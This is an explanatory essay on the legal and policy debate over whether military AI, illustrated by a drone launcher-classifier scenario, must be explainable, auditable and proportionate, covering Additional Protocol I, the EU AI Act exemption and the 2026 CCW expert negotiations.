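# Auditability, Explainability and Proportionality Requirements for Military AI

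## What the three requirements mean for military AI

Auditability, explainability and proportionality requirements for military AI are rules, a few binding and most voluntary, about what people must be able to check, understand and limit when armed forces use artificial intelligence. Armed forces already use AI for tasks ranging from recruitment and equipment maintenance to surveillance and targeting, as Marijan noted in *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2025), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI. Much of this software is a learned system, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data rather than rules a person wrote. A reviewer can work out what an ordinary program will do by reading its code, but the code of a learned system is mostly instructions for multiplying and adding, which give the reviewer almost no idea how the system will treat a particular case. Governments, engineers and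 lawyers disagree about what should replace reading the code.

Suppose an army flies reconnaissance drones over a contested district. An image classifier, a machine-learning system that labels pictures, flags vehicles in the footage that look like rocket launchers. A second program ranks the flagged vehicles by combining the classifier's score with radio intercepts, recent movements and the distance to the army's own troops. An officer reads the list and approves or refuses a strike on each entry. The top entry is a long flat-bed lorry beside a row of houses, which the classifier scored 0.91 for "launcher". It may drive off within minutes.

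### How the classifier arrives at a score

To build the classifier, engineers gather many thousands of aerial photographs, and people label each one: launcher, lorry, bus, tractor. The classifier itself is a mathematical function f(x; θ). Here x is the list of pixel values in a photograph and θ is the list of parameters, which in an ordinary image network runs to tens of millions of numbers. The parameters start at random values. A photograph passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear step, such as replacing every negative number with zero. The last layer yields one score for each label. A loss function ℓ then measures how far those scores lie from the label y that a person gave, and training looks for parameters that make the average loss over all n photographs small:

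L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

The search proceeds by small corrections. A computer works out the gradient ∇L(θ), which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters a short distance the other way, with η setting the size of the step:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

After many thousands of steps, the scores mostly agree with the labels. The engineers then freeze the parameters and test the classifier on photographs held back from training.

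The loss falls whenever the classifier gives the right label, whatever features of the photograph it relies on. If most of the launchers in the training photographs stood on soft ground with deep wheel ruts around them, a classifier that responds to ruts will do nearly as well in training as one that responds to launch tubes. An engineer cannot tell which of these the classifier learned by looking through θ, because no single parameter stands for "tube" or "rut". Nearly all the parameters help to score every photograph, and because of the non-linear steps, the effect of one depends on the values of many others. Someone with the whole file could repeat each multiplication that led to 0.91 for the lorry and would then have a complete record of the arithmetic, but not a reason that the officer could weigh.

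Engineers call a system opaque, or a black box, when people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. Opacity differs from secrecy because publishing the system's parameters would not remove it. Researchers have methods for recovering partial reasons for a trained network's outputs, but they disagree about how far to trust the results.

### Four properties that can come apart

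Explainability is the degree to which a person can get accurate, usable reasons for a system's output. For the lorry, a usable reason might be that the classifier responded to a row of parallel cylinders on the vehicle's bed. That reason would be inaccurate if the classifier had actually responded to the ruts. Marijan reports that the US National Academies distinguished in 2022 between explanation after the event and "display transparency", a real-time view of what a system is doing. The officer with a few minutes to spare needs the real-time view, while an investigator six months later needs the explanation. Some writers prefer the term "understandability", because the person who has to use a technically correct account may still not understand it.

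Traceability means keeping records that link an output to its data, model version, settings and human decisions. Predictability is how well people can foresee what a system will do in given conditions, whether or not they can explain why. Auditability is the degree to which someone other than the system's builder or user can check, from records and tests, how it was built and what it did. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines it similarly, as the capacity for systematic and independent evaluation against standards set in advance, and adds that a system can be auditable without being transparent or explainable.

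Variations on the example show that these properties are only loosely connected. Suppose the army logs the drone frame, the classifier's version number, the score, the rank, the officer's name and the forty seconds that passed before approval. The process is then traceable, because an investigator can reconstruct the morning exactly and get 0.91 again by running the same frame through the same version. But the investigator still can't tell from the log why the classifier produced that score.

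Suppose the army then tests the classifier on tens of thousands of new images from the same district. The officers learn that it performs steadily in daylight, does badly at dusk and tends to confuse launchers with timber lorries. They can now predict its mistakes quite well under those conditions, but the classifier is as opaque as before.

A system can also be explainable without being predictable. An engineer could replace the network with a rule that flags any vehicle that is longer than nine metres, has cylinders on its bed and is within two kilometres of a known firing position. Those three conditions would be the true reasons for every flag. But if the enemy started welding drainpipe onto farm lorries, nobody could predict how often the rule would be wrong.

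Finally, the classifier's builder might keep perfect logs but show them to no outsider, which gives traceability without auditability. An outside team might also test the classifier with its own photographs even though nobody had logged the strikes. This audit would be partial, because the team could check how the system behaves in general but not what it did on a given morning. Auditability depends on records more than the other properties depend on each other. Verma and colleagues write that explainability also makes audits more effective, and that its absence in complex models is a serious obstacle for auditors. The four properties are logically separable but often help one another in practice.

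Predictability needs care because an officer can misread a score of 0.91 as a 91 per cent chance that the lorry is a launcher, when the real chance can be much lower. Suppose that a thousand vehicles pass under the drones, ten of them launchers, and that the classifier flags nine of the launchers and 2 per cent of the other vehicles. About twenty of its flags will be wrong, so fewer than one in three will be right. The officer can learn this only from tests that match the district, including its proportion of launchers, and not from an explanation of one lorry's score.

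People in the field do not always keep the terms apart. Marijan quotes an Israeli colonel who was sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". He added that he wanted to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process without knowing what each artificial neuron was doing. That requires much more than keeping records, though somewhat less than having reasons for each output.

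Official texts vary as well. *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law* (Liivoja, 2025) compares seven national and international lists of principles. Where the American list has "traceable", the British has "understanding", NATO's has "explainability and traceability", and a US-sponsored political declaration of 2023 has "transparent and auditable". The lists also differ on what personnel should understand, from the technology and how it was developed to the outputs alone. So two governments can both endorse "explainable AI" and take on quite different duties.

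### One word for two kinds of proportionality

The word "proportionality" causes more serious confusion, because policy texts use it for two largely unrelated ideas. Proportionality in attack is a rule of the law of war that forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the military advantage it anticipates. Proportionate assurance is the management principle that testing, approval and oversight should be stricter where the possible harm is greater. An army that spends a week checking its payroll software and two years checking its launcher classifier is practising proportionate assurance, but those checks do not determine whether a strike on the lorry would kill too many of the people in the houses.

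How well an AI system was tested does not determine whether an attack using it is proportionate. The army might test its classifier to the highest standard and then use it in an attack that kills forty civilians to destroy one empty launcher. Or it might rush an untested classifier into service and strike a real launcher in open desert, with no civilians for many miles. The second attack would not break the rule against excessive civilian harm, however reckless it was to field the classifier untested. Liivoja explains that proportionality in the law of war is one specific limit on collateral damage, and that no general principle requires armed forces to minimise every undesirable consequence of their actions.

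Proportionate assurance needs a way to show that the checks were enough. A common one is the assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated setting. For the classifier, the main claim might be that it is fit to flag vehicles for an officer's attention by day in this district. Narrower claims about the training photographs, the error rates and the officers' training would support it, each backed by test results or records. The main claim would not cover use outside daylight hours or in another district unless someone supplied new evidence.

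### The treaty rules, and whom they bind

The most relevant rules here are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits as indiscriminate any attack that "may be expected to cause" incidental civilian death or injury, damage to civilian property, or a combination of these, if the harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The rule compares expected harm with anticipated advantage, so The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law says that an attack's lawfulness depends on an honest evaluation of what commanders knew when they planned it, not on hindsight.

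Article 57 turns this limit into duties for the people who plan and decide on attacks. Its first paragraph requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. Under paragraph 2(a), planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must also take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods of attack, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and must not launch an attack whose expected civilian harm would be excessive. They must cancel an attack if it later becomes apparent that it is unlawful. "Feasible" means practicable or practically possible in the military and humanitarian circumstances at the time. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) concedes that the term's meaning is often controversial in practice. For example, sending another drone over the lorry for a closer look may be feasible, but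 it may not be if the delay could give a launcher time to fire.

The officer has to weigh the harm to the people in the houses against the military value of destroying a launcher. If the lorry carries timber, destroying it has no military value, and the lorry is a civilian object that no one may attack. A classification error by the software therefore makes this comparison wrong before the officer begins it. The officer's decision is judged legally on what the officer knew, so it matters what the officer had learned about how often such flags are right.

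Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must then conduct what lawyers call a weapons review, to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The treaty does not specify how to conduct the review, so the ICRC's January 2006 guide drew its procedure from interpretation and state practice. Neither the classifier nor the ranking program fires anything, and the wording of Article 36 does not settle whether they count as a means or method of warfare.

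The vast majority of states have joined the Protocol and are bound by it as a treaty. The United States and Israel have not, as a speaker with ties to the Israel Defense Forces noted in a personal capacity at a round table recorded by the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL, 2021). Their obligations come instead from custom, the rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law. Custom covers some of the three articles more fully than others.

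- Proportionality in attack stands on the firmest ground. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, who compiled the Red Cross study of customary law, state it as Rule 14 in nearly the words of Article 51(5)(b), and hold that it applies in civil wars as well as in wars between states.
- On precautions, the same speaker at the round table accepted that custom requires some of them, but noted disagreement about how far the customary duty matches the exact scope and phrasing of Article 57.
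- Weapons review is the most doubtful. *The development of new anti-personnel weapons* (2017) treats Article 36 as no new law at all, only a codification of the duty to carry out one's obligations in good faith. The Red Cross guide is more guarded and speaks of the "interest" that every state has in reviewing its weapons, whether or not it has joined the Protocol.

None of the three articles mentions explanation, audit or prediction. Liivoja observes that a soldier needs no deep knowledge of projectile physics or wound ballistics to fire a rifle lawfully. He also argues that taking constant care and making an informed choice between weapons require understanding what a system can and cannot do. Much of the legal disagreement starts over how much understanding is required when even a system's own engineers cannot trace how it turns an image into a score.

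### Why defence ministries write their own rules

Civilian law has begun to regulate opaque software directly. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts systems by risk and requires the makers of high-risk ones to manage risks, prepare technical documentation, store logs and give users adequate information. In some cases an independent body examines the product before it reaches the market. If the classifier were a tool for screening welfare claims, the law would require many of the records that an auditor would want.

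Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by public or private bodies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left that paragraph unchanged. The Act's *Recital 24* justifies the exclusion on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for lethal force and other military activities.

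The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a contractor sells the launcher classifier only to armies, the Act does not apply to it. If the contractor markets the same product to armies and border police, the contractor must comply with the Act, although the army's own use remains exempt. An army that buys a civilian classifier off the shelf and uses it on lorries is also exempt for that use. If the police later borrow the army's classifier to watch a motorway, the Act applies again. The boundaries are less clear than these examples suggest. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, expects it to be difficult to distinguish national security, which the Act excludes, from public security, which it does not.

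The general law that Recital 24 refers to is the treaty law discussed in the preceding pages, which contains no specific rules on logs, test sets or model versions. Liivoja attributes the spread of voluntary principles to this lack of a tailor-made framework. The defence ministries that buy and use the systems decide the details, and in most cases whether to have any.

### Office tools, decision support and weapons

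Those ministries buy software for different jobs. Office tools sort job applications, schedule repairs or forecast demand for spare parts. They can produce unfair decisions or expose private data, and ordinary employment and privacy law covers much of this harm. A decision-support system gives a commander or analyst information, rankings or recommendations. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

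The distinction depends on how the model is used. The same launcher classifier, with identical parameters, could label old photographs in an archive, produce the officer's ranked list, or guide a loitering munition that circles over the district and dives on anything that scores above 0.9. An error in the archive wastes a minute of an archivist's time. On the ranked list, an error does harm if the officer fails to catch it. The munition strikes without anyone checking the score first.

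The line between decision support and autonomous weapons also depends on what the human does. An officer who looks at the footage, asks for another pass and sometimes rejects a target is making a decision, but an officer who uses the same system to approve two hundred targets in a shift, at twenty seconds each, is doing little more than signing off. Accounts of Israeli target-generation software in Gaza have raised this concern, though Marijan notes that Israel denies using AI to select targets without human involvement and has released little about how the systems work.

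### Three views and the questions between them

Some argue that the laws of war already require understandable systems. On this view, an officer who cannot find out why the lorry is at the top of the list cannot verify the target or take constant care, and approves the strike on trust.

Others think tested performance is enough. Commanders have always relied on equipment they could not explain. Marijan reports the philosopher Nathan Gabriel Wood's argument that commanders can use a system lawfully and ethically if they know when it will work and when it will not, and act on that knowledge. A third group would make the requirements stricter as risk rises, with light requirements for the archive tool, substantial ones for the ranked list and the strictest for the munition. Marijan leans toward this view.

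The disagreement is largely about facts. Requiring systems to be understandable makes sense only if someone can explain a learned model truthfully. Otherwise, the requirement amounts to a ban on these models. Its drawbacks also depend on how much less accurate explainable models are. Even a truthful explanation might not improve operators' decisions. Wood fears that explanations will make a system seem less prone to error than it is, and that people will use it with less care.

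Those who trust in performance have to show that testing can replace explanation, even when an enemy has every reason to create conditions the tests left out. Any scheme that grades systems by risk needs to settle whether software can judge if civilian harm would be excessive, because the answer determines how far the ranking program may go beyond finding vehicles and into weighing lives against military advantage. All three positions also assume that somebody checks, but it is unclear whether anyone can audit a secret system, or who would do it when the contractor, the army and the state all have reasons to keep outsiders away from the logs.

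## The view that the laws of war require understandable systems

People who hold this view infer the requirement from attackers' existing treaty duties. They argue that an attacker cannot carry out these duties while relying on a system that the attacker does not understand. Kwik and Van Engers (2021), in *Algorithmic fog of war*, set out the argument in detail and conclude that armed forces would break the law if they pursued performance alone "while sacrificing all interpretability", by which they mean people's ability to follow how a system connects its inputs to its outputs. The ICRC similarly argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that opaque functioning can leave users of autonomous weapons without control over the weapons' effects, and that this "potentially renders them indiscriminate by nature".

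### The argument from precautions

The argument has four steps:

1. Before an attack, planners must do everything feasible to verify the target, and they must take feasible precautions to limit civilian harm.
2. To do this, they have to foresee and judge what their weapons and tools will do in the circumstances of that attack.
3. People who do not understand how a system responds to those circumstances cannot foresee what it will do.
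4. They may therefore not use the system to verify targets or limit harm.

The duty to take precautions comes directly from the treaty, and its wording supports the point about foresight. Kwik and Van Engers note that words such as "expected" and "anticipated" oblige a commander to make a forecast. Corn (2026), formerly the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, makes a similar point about information in general in *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War*, writing that timely and accurate information is often critical to meeting legal duties in war.

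The third step is disputed, because a commander might be able to forecast from test results alone. Kwik and Van Engers doubt that test results are enough. A gunner adjusts for wind, visibility and distance, which have fairly intuitive effects, but a learned system's performance may also depend on how many other people and vehicles are nearby, whether they are hostile, and what the enemy does to deceive it. The test data may differ from battlefield conditions, and nobody can list every situation in which a system might fail at a complex task.

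The launcher classifier shows why understanding a system is useful even when its success rate is known. On the earlier figures, it raises about 29 flags for every thousand vehicles, and nine of them are right. Suppose that 18 of the 20 false flags are timber lorries from a local sawmill. On days when the mill is closed, about nine flags in eleven will be right. An officer who knows only the overall rate won't know that flags are more reliable on those days, but one who knows that the classifier mistakes timber lorries for launchers can ask for another drone pass whenever the mill is running.

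This officer is better placed to take precautions because testing revealed the pattern of errors and someone told the officer about it. Nobody had to explain the score of 0.91. The argument is therefore much clearer support for a duty to understand the system in general than for a duty to explain each output.

### Three demands under one heading

Writers often treat three different requirements as one: an explanation of each output, a general understanding of the system, and predictable effects.

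Kwik and Van Engers do not expect a commander to obtain an explanation of each output before an attack. They point out that this would take advanced technical knowledge or an expert on hand to trace the algorithm, which they consider unrealistic when lives are at stake. The ICRC comes closer to demanding such explanations when it objects to weapons whose opacity prevents users from "understanding, predicting or explaining the system's output". However, its example is a weapon that keeps learning after activation, unlike the launcher classifier, whose parameters are frozen.

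Kwik and Van Engers ask for a general understanding of the system. They write that a commander needs "a reasonable understanding of how the capability will work in that situation", and they think knowing how changes in the inputs affect the system's behaviour would probably be enough. They say engineers should learn this during design and testing and pass it on to users, if necessary as rules about when not to use the system.

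Their example of what happens otherwise is the Patriot, an American air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. Investigators found that a main cause was too little attention during design to finding the system's weaknesses. The operators did not know about those weaknesses, so they could not guard against them.

The ICRC puts most weight on predictable effects. Its standing recommendation, in *Autonomous weapons*, is to ban autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The 2026 position paper extends this to their functioning. It also says that commanders must make sure in advance that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful throughout the area and period in which the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. The ICRC thinks this is possible only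 if strict limits on the weapon and its surroundings keep the number of possible outcomes small.

Limits of this kind can make effects predictable even when the software is opaque. If a munition searches for warships for twenty minutes over a stretch of sea with no civilian shipping, it can hit few things, whether or not anyone can explain its image recognition. A pressure mine, by contrast, is easy to explain, but the soldier who lays it does not know who will step on it. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons for this reason, so its concern about autonomous weapons is much older than machine learning.

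The ICRC also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that directly target people. This ban has little to do with opacity, since it would cover even a weapon whose every decision engineers could explain. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC says it can hardly envisage realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violations. One reason is that a soldier who was a lawful target when the weapon was activated may be wounded or surrendering by the time it strikes.

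For the remaining autonomous weapons, the ICRC would allow only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. This would exclude a bus used to carry troops, because it may be carrying civilians by the time the weapon detects it.

Parts of this programme go beyond existing law, as the ICRC acknowledges. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it wrote that existing rules already prohibit some autonomous weapons but "do not hold all the answers". Only the ICRC's reading of existing rules can support the claim that the law already requires understandable systems, because its proposed ban on targeting people would be new law.

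### What an investigator has to establish

The second main argument concerns what happens after an attack. The Geneva Conventions require states to suppress violations, which includes investigating them and preventing their repetition, and to prosecute the gravest ones. Kwik and Van Engers argue that opacity hinders both duties.

Suppose the officer approves the strike on the lorry, a family dies, and the wreckage turns out to be full of timber. If other units use the same classifier, the army has to correct the fault everywhere or withdraw the software. But the remedy depends on the cause, and investigators may not be able to tell whether the classifier responded to the logs, to the ruts beside the road or to something the enemy had painted on the lorry.

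Prosecutors face a further problem, because they have to show what a person knew and intended. The International Criminal Court generally requires that the accused knew the result "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Some legal systems require less, such as that the person knew of a risk and was willing to take it. Kwik and Van Engers think prosecutors will fail to meet even this lower standard if the user "operates in complete obscurity".

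They illustrate the problem with a case from finance. In *United States v. Coscia*, decided on appeal in 2017, a trader had used an algorithm to manipulate markets with false orders. The court relied heavily on testimony that he had asked for this function. If he had asked only for maximum profit and the software had learned to place false orders by itself, there might have been little intent to prove.

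Opacity can also make causation harder to establish. If wind carries a missile into a block of flats, the person who fired it still caused the deaths, because wind is foreseeable. Courts may hesitate to attribute deaths to the user when the cause was an unknown mixture of user settings, surroundings and enemy deception. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity could then protect users and designers by keeping them ignorant.

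Campaigners make the point more broadly. The Stop Killer Robots coalition told diplomats in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control over weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) urges governments to acknowledge that the technical design of military AI systems creates new problems for transparency and accountability.

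The argument is more persuasive about finding causes than about proving guilt. If the officer had read that two in three flags were wrong and approved the strike without checking further, a prosecutor could prove awareness of the risk without explaining the classifier. That requires good records of what people knew and did. Even with an explanation, there may be no one to convict, since the law does not punish reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Opacity does the most damage when the failure does not appear in any test report, because investigators then struggle to decide whether anyone should have foreseen it.

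### Treaty silence and the soldier's rifle

Critics object that no treaty mentions explainability and that commanders have always used weapons they could not explain. Liivoja gives the example of a rifleman, who does not need to understand ballistics to shoot lawfully. Kwik and Van Engers concede that the law does not explicitly prohibit opaque AI, that no weapon is perfectly accurate, and that an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful.

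The treaties do not mention understandable systems, but this is weak evidence against a requirement, because they leave out most practical methods. They contain no rule about consulting maps, for example, yet an officer who ordered a strike without checking an available map would have neglected a feasible precaution.

Soldiers' ignorance of ballistics does little harm because they still know roughly where a rifle bullet will go, and that distance and wind will spoil the shot. An officer using a learned classifier may not be able to predict its behavior as well, because a feature that the officer would never think to check, such as wheel ruts, can cause it to fail.

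Kwik and Van Engers cite the precedent of the M-87 Orkan, a rocket system used against Zagreb in the 1990s. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded it as indiscriminate there because it could not be aimed at specific targets in the city. Since the problem was where the rockets might land, the case supports a legal requirement of predictable effects, and arguably one of general understanding, but it does not support a requirement that every output come with reasons.

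Kwik and Van Engers hold that *fully* opaque AI, which offers "no degree of interpretability", is inconsistent with states' obligations under the law of war. They note that opacity comes in degrees, so this conclusion does not by itself rule out a system that people can partly understand. They leave it unclear whether thorough testing of an opaque model could by itself give a commander the reasonable understanding they require. If it could, their argument would hardly restrict an army that tested its systems well and briefed its officers.

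The two main statements of the view also do not cover the officer's ranked list. Kwik and Van Engers exclude purely digital systems that support tactical decisions, and the ICRC excludes decision-support tools from its paper. Human Rights Watch, however, addresses AI in the military use of force generally, including the danger that "probabilistic outputs" will replace the qualitative judgments the law requires.

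The argument from precautions can extend to the list, because an officer must verify a target whatever evidence they use. But an officer who treats the list as a tip, studies the footage and orders another pass has verified the target by other means. The argument applies fully only when the officer relies on the score alone.

### The September 2026 text

Governments argued over these distinctions in Geneva during 2026, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The 1980 treaty has protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, and its 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts had a mandate to agree "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft, covered only weapons that can engage a target without intervention, so it would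 not cover a target list that waits for an officer's approval.

The wording on understanding these weapons changed repeatedly. In January, Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks, recorded complaints that previously agreed language on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. It had returned by July, when paragraph 39(c) of the draft imposed "requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability" on the weapons' operation and functioning, according to the ICRC's August working paper. Paragraph 32 prohibited using them where their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. The ICRC said the two paragraphs together put the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks into practice.

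At the experts' final meeting, from 31 August to 4 September, the British delegate objected that "none of the terms predictable, explainable and traceable have distinct legal meaning", according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). She added that they were widely used technical terms. In her view, traceability was about reconstructing a system's data and decision logic, so the text could simply refer to explainability. Britain still wanted a system's "performance, behaviour and outputs" to be explainable to those deciding on its development and use, which is a stronger demand than Kwik and Van Engers make of commanders.

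Australia, supported by Singapore, wanted to qualify the terms with a word such as "adequately". Mexico and Peru defended the original wording. Ukraine, which was at war, called the requirements for predictability and reliability "ordinary common sense", since any responsible user would want them.

The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a compromise on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript for that day, he acknowledged that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed in the law of war, so he had added an explanation of what they meant and required in this context. He had also replaced a duty to ensure understanding, which he thought difficult to guarantee, with a duty to ensure that the matter "can be understood". An army could meet the new version by making good information available, even if a particular officer never understood it.

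The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. Presenting it the following week, in den Bosch described a requirement that "the use and anticipated effects" of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood". He was summarizing the report aloud, and the quotation comes from another automatic transcript, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He did not mention explainability, traceability or predictability by name. The requirement as he described it concerns use and effects, so it is closer to general understanding and predictable effects than to explanations of individual outputs.

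Several governments were disappointed. Austria complained about deletions and about fundamental changes that a few delegations had introduced at the last minute. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on applying human judgment and control. France listed reviews of modified weapons and the technical features of tests and evaluations among the subjects still to be settled.

The agreement does not create a new legal duty to understand these systems. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements neither created obligations nor altered existing ones. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also held that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. An outside auditor could therefore not rely on the text to obtain either.

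### American and Russian objections, and the November mandate

The United States did not object to the idea that users should understand their weapons. In September its delegate wanted the text to state existing legal rules accurately and to clearly mark anything that was not law. He pointed out that delegations belonged to different treaties, which mattered to the United States because it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. Afterwards the United States praised the agreed paragraphs on control and human judgment. It asked for more expert work on how existing rules apply and for governments to voluntarily share information about their practice.

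Russia objects on more basic grounds. It considers existing law fully applicable to weapons that use AI, and sees no "convincing arguments" for preventive restrictions or bans. It expects such weapons to bring large advantages, including better compliance with the law of war. Russia agrees that human control is important but wants each state to choose the form and method of that control. The American and Russian positions are both compatible with a duty to foresee a weapon's effects, but neither government accepts that this duty already calls for a new treaty.

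Austria answers that leaving the details to each state would produce many national interpretations and weaken the law. The concern is reasonable, because governments attach many meanings to "explainable". But it is an argument for clearer rules, and does not show that the present rules already require explanations.

According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), more than 70 states, including 66 parties to the Convention, were ready by August to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. In October the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The news outlet Anews, quoting the ICRC, reported that 163 states backed the call.

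The Convention's parties held their review conference in November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Under the consensus rule, a single objection would have blocked the proposal.

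On 21 November the conference instead gave the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. They are to develop an instrument on how the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, and other possible measures. In 2028 they will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol, according to a second Anews report. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate one and repeated its call to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people.

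## The view that tested performance is enough

People who hold this view agree that attackers must foresee what their weapons will do, but they do not think foresight depends on explanations. If tests and experience show when a system works and when it fails, a commander can use it responsibly without knowing how it reaches its outputs. Wood (2024) makes one of the fullest cases for this position in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. American defence policy tends toward the same view, though officials have never adopted his whole argument.

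### Counting the errors that reach civilians

People in houses beside a lorry are safer if the classifier rarely mistakes lorries for launchers. A good explanation after a mistake does not help them. The argument from performance therefore starts with how many wrong strikes each available system would lead to.

Suppose the army could replace its opaque classifier with an explainable one that finds just as many launchers but flags 5 per cent of the other vehicles instead of 2 per cent. For every thousand vehicles, ten of them launchers, the opaque classifier raises about 20 false flags and the explainable one about 50. Officers review every flag and miss a share m of the false ones, so that

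wrong strikes = false flags × m

Officers who miss 10 per cent of false flags will approve two wrong strikes with the opaque classifier and five with the explainable one. To approve only two with the explainable classifier, they would have to miss only 4 per cent, so the explanations would have to cut their misses by more than half just to make up for the lost accuracy. These figures are invented, and a smaller gap in accuracy or a more useful explanation would reverse the result. But anyone who wants to require explanations has to weigh their benefit against any loss of accuracy.

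The system can also miss a real launcher, which may go on to fire at soldiers or at a town. The army can usually reduce false flags only by raising the threshold, which means missing more launchers. Wood assumes that armed forces acting in good faith will set their systems to accept more missed targets in return for fewer false ones. He bases this on Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, which requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

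### Opacity in soldiers, dogs and missiles

Commanders already rely on weapons, animals and people whose inner workings they cannot inspect. Wood points out that most autonomous weapons in service use no AI. For example, anti-radiation missiles home in on radar signals, and ship defences pick out incoming missiles mainly by speed and heading. Wood claims that users of these simple weapons need only know when the weapons will work, but he expects more from users of opaque learned systems.

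His model for those is the combat assault dog. The army trains the dog extensively and pairs it with a handler. The dog usually behaves as expected, but when it doesn't, nobody can look into its mind to find out why. An animal psychologist may know more about what drives dogs in general but still predict this dog's behavior less well than its handler does.

Wood illustrates the point with his dog, Buddy. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing, one of which means that Buddy knows there is food nearby and must be leashed immediately. He could tell a stranger that this kind is faster and more frantic, but the stranger would not know what to compare it with.

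A report for the UN's disarmament research institute observed that the operators of a drone mapping a tunnel cannot know in advance exactly what it will do, because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of soldiers sent into the tunnel. A commander needs a forecast of how the drone or the soldier will respond to given conditions.

These comparisons show that opacity alone doesn't make something unfit for war, but they are weaker support for trusting any particular learned system. A commander has roughly the same eyesight and common sense as a soldier, and can guess that dusk or smoke will cause the soldier to make mistakes. Few commanders would guess that wheel ruts could mislead a classifier. The army also copies one classifier to every unit, so every unit is exposed to the same mistake, whereas a hundred soldiers or dogs will go wrong in different ways. Soldiers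 can also answer questions and face punishment. Wood accepts that animals and machines differ in many ways, but bases his case on the fact that both can be generally predictable and occasionally surprising.

Familiarity also takes time to develop. A handler can work with the same dog for years, but Wood and Rebera (2026) note in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that engineers may retrain a learned system within months or weeks, and that a new version can make the old one obsolete before anyone has fully reviewed it. A handler's intuitions about the old version may then be misleading.

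### What delay costs

Supporters of the performance view can add that waiting for explanations also harms people. Suppose officers approve eight wrong strikes a month without the classifier and would approve two with it. Each month the army delays using the classifier to build explanation tools then results in six more wrong strikes, in addition to whatever the undetected launchers destroy.

This reasoning depends on knowing that the classifier would bring the number down to two. The army can learn that only by testing, which also takes time. If it fields the classifier untested, it may be replacing a known error rate with a worse one. The argument is therefore a better reason to skip explanations than to skip tests.

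Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the argument official in a memo on counter-drone systems on 28 September 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using such a system, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Lawyers should finish their weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need, and officials will grant interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. In a statement that appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*, his department said the memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise violations of law.

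Delay matters especially here, because the targets are machines that may be about to hit a base. It matters less with the launcher classifier, where a hasty approval could kill the family next to the lorry.

### Where Wood limits the claim

Wood writes that explanations for engineers, designers and troubleshooters "ought to be incorporated to the greatest extent possible". His doubts are about explanations for the people who use the system in combat.

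If a weapon operates with no human supervision after launch, nobody is there to read an explanation. Engineers could list in advance everything that might influence the weapon, but the list would be either too long to use or too short to be accurate. Where a person does supervise the system, Wood fears that explainability will become a "check box" for approving its use. An army might then assign people with only general training, or move operators from one system to another, because it assumes the explanations will tell them what they need to know.

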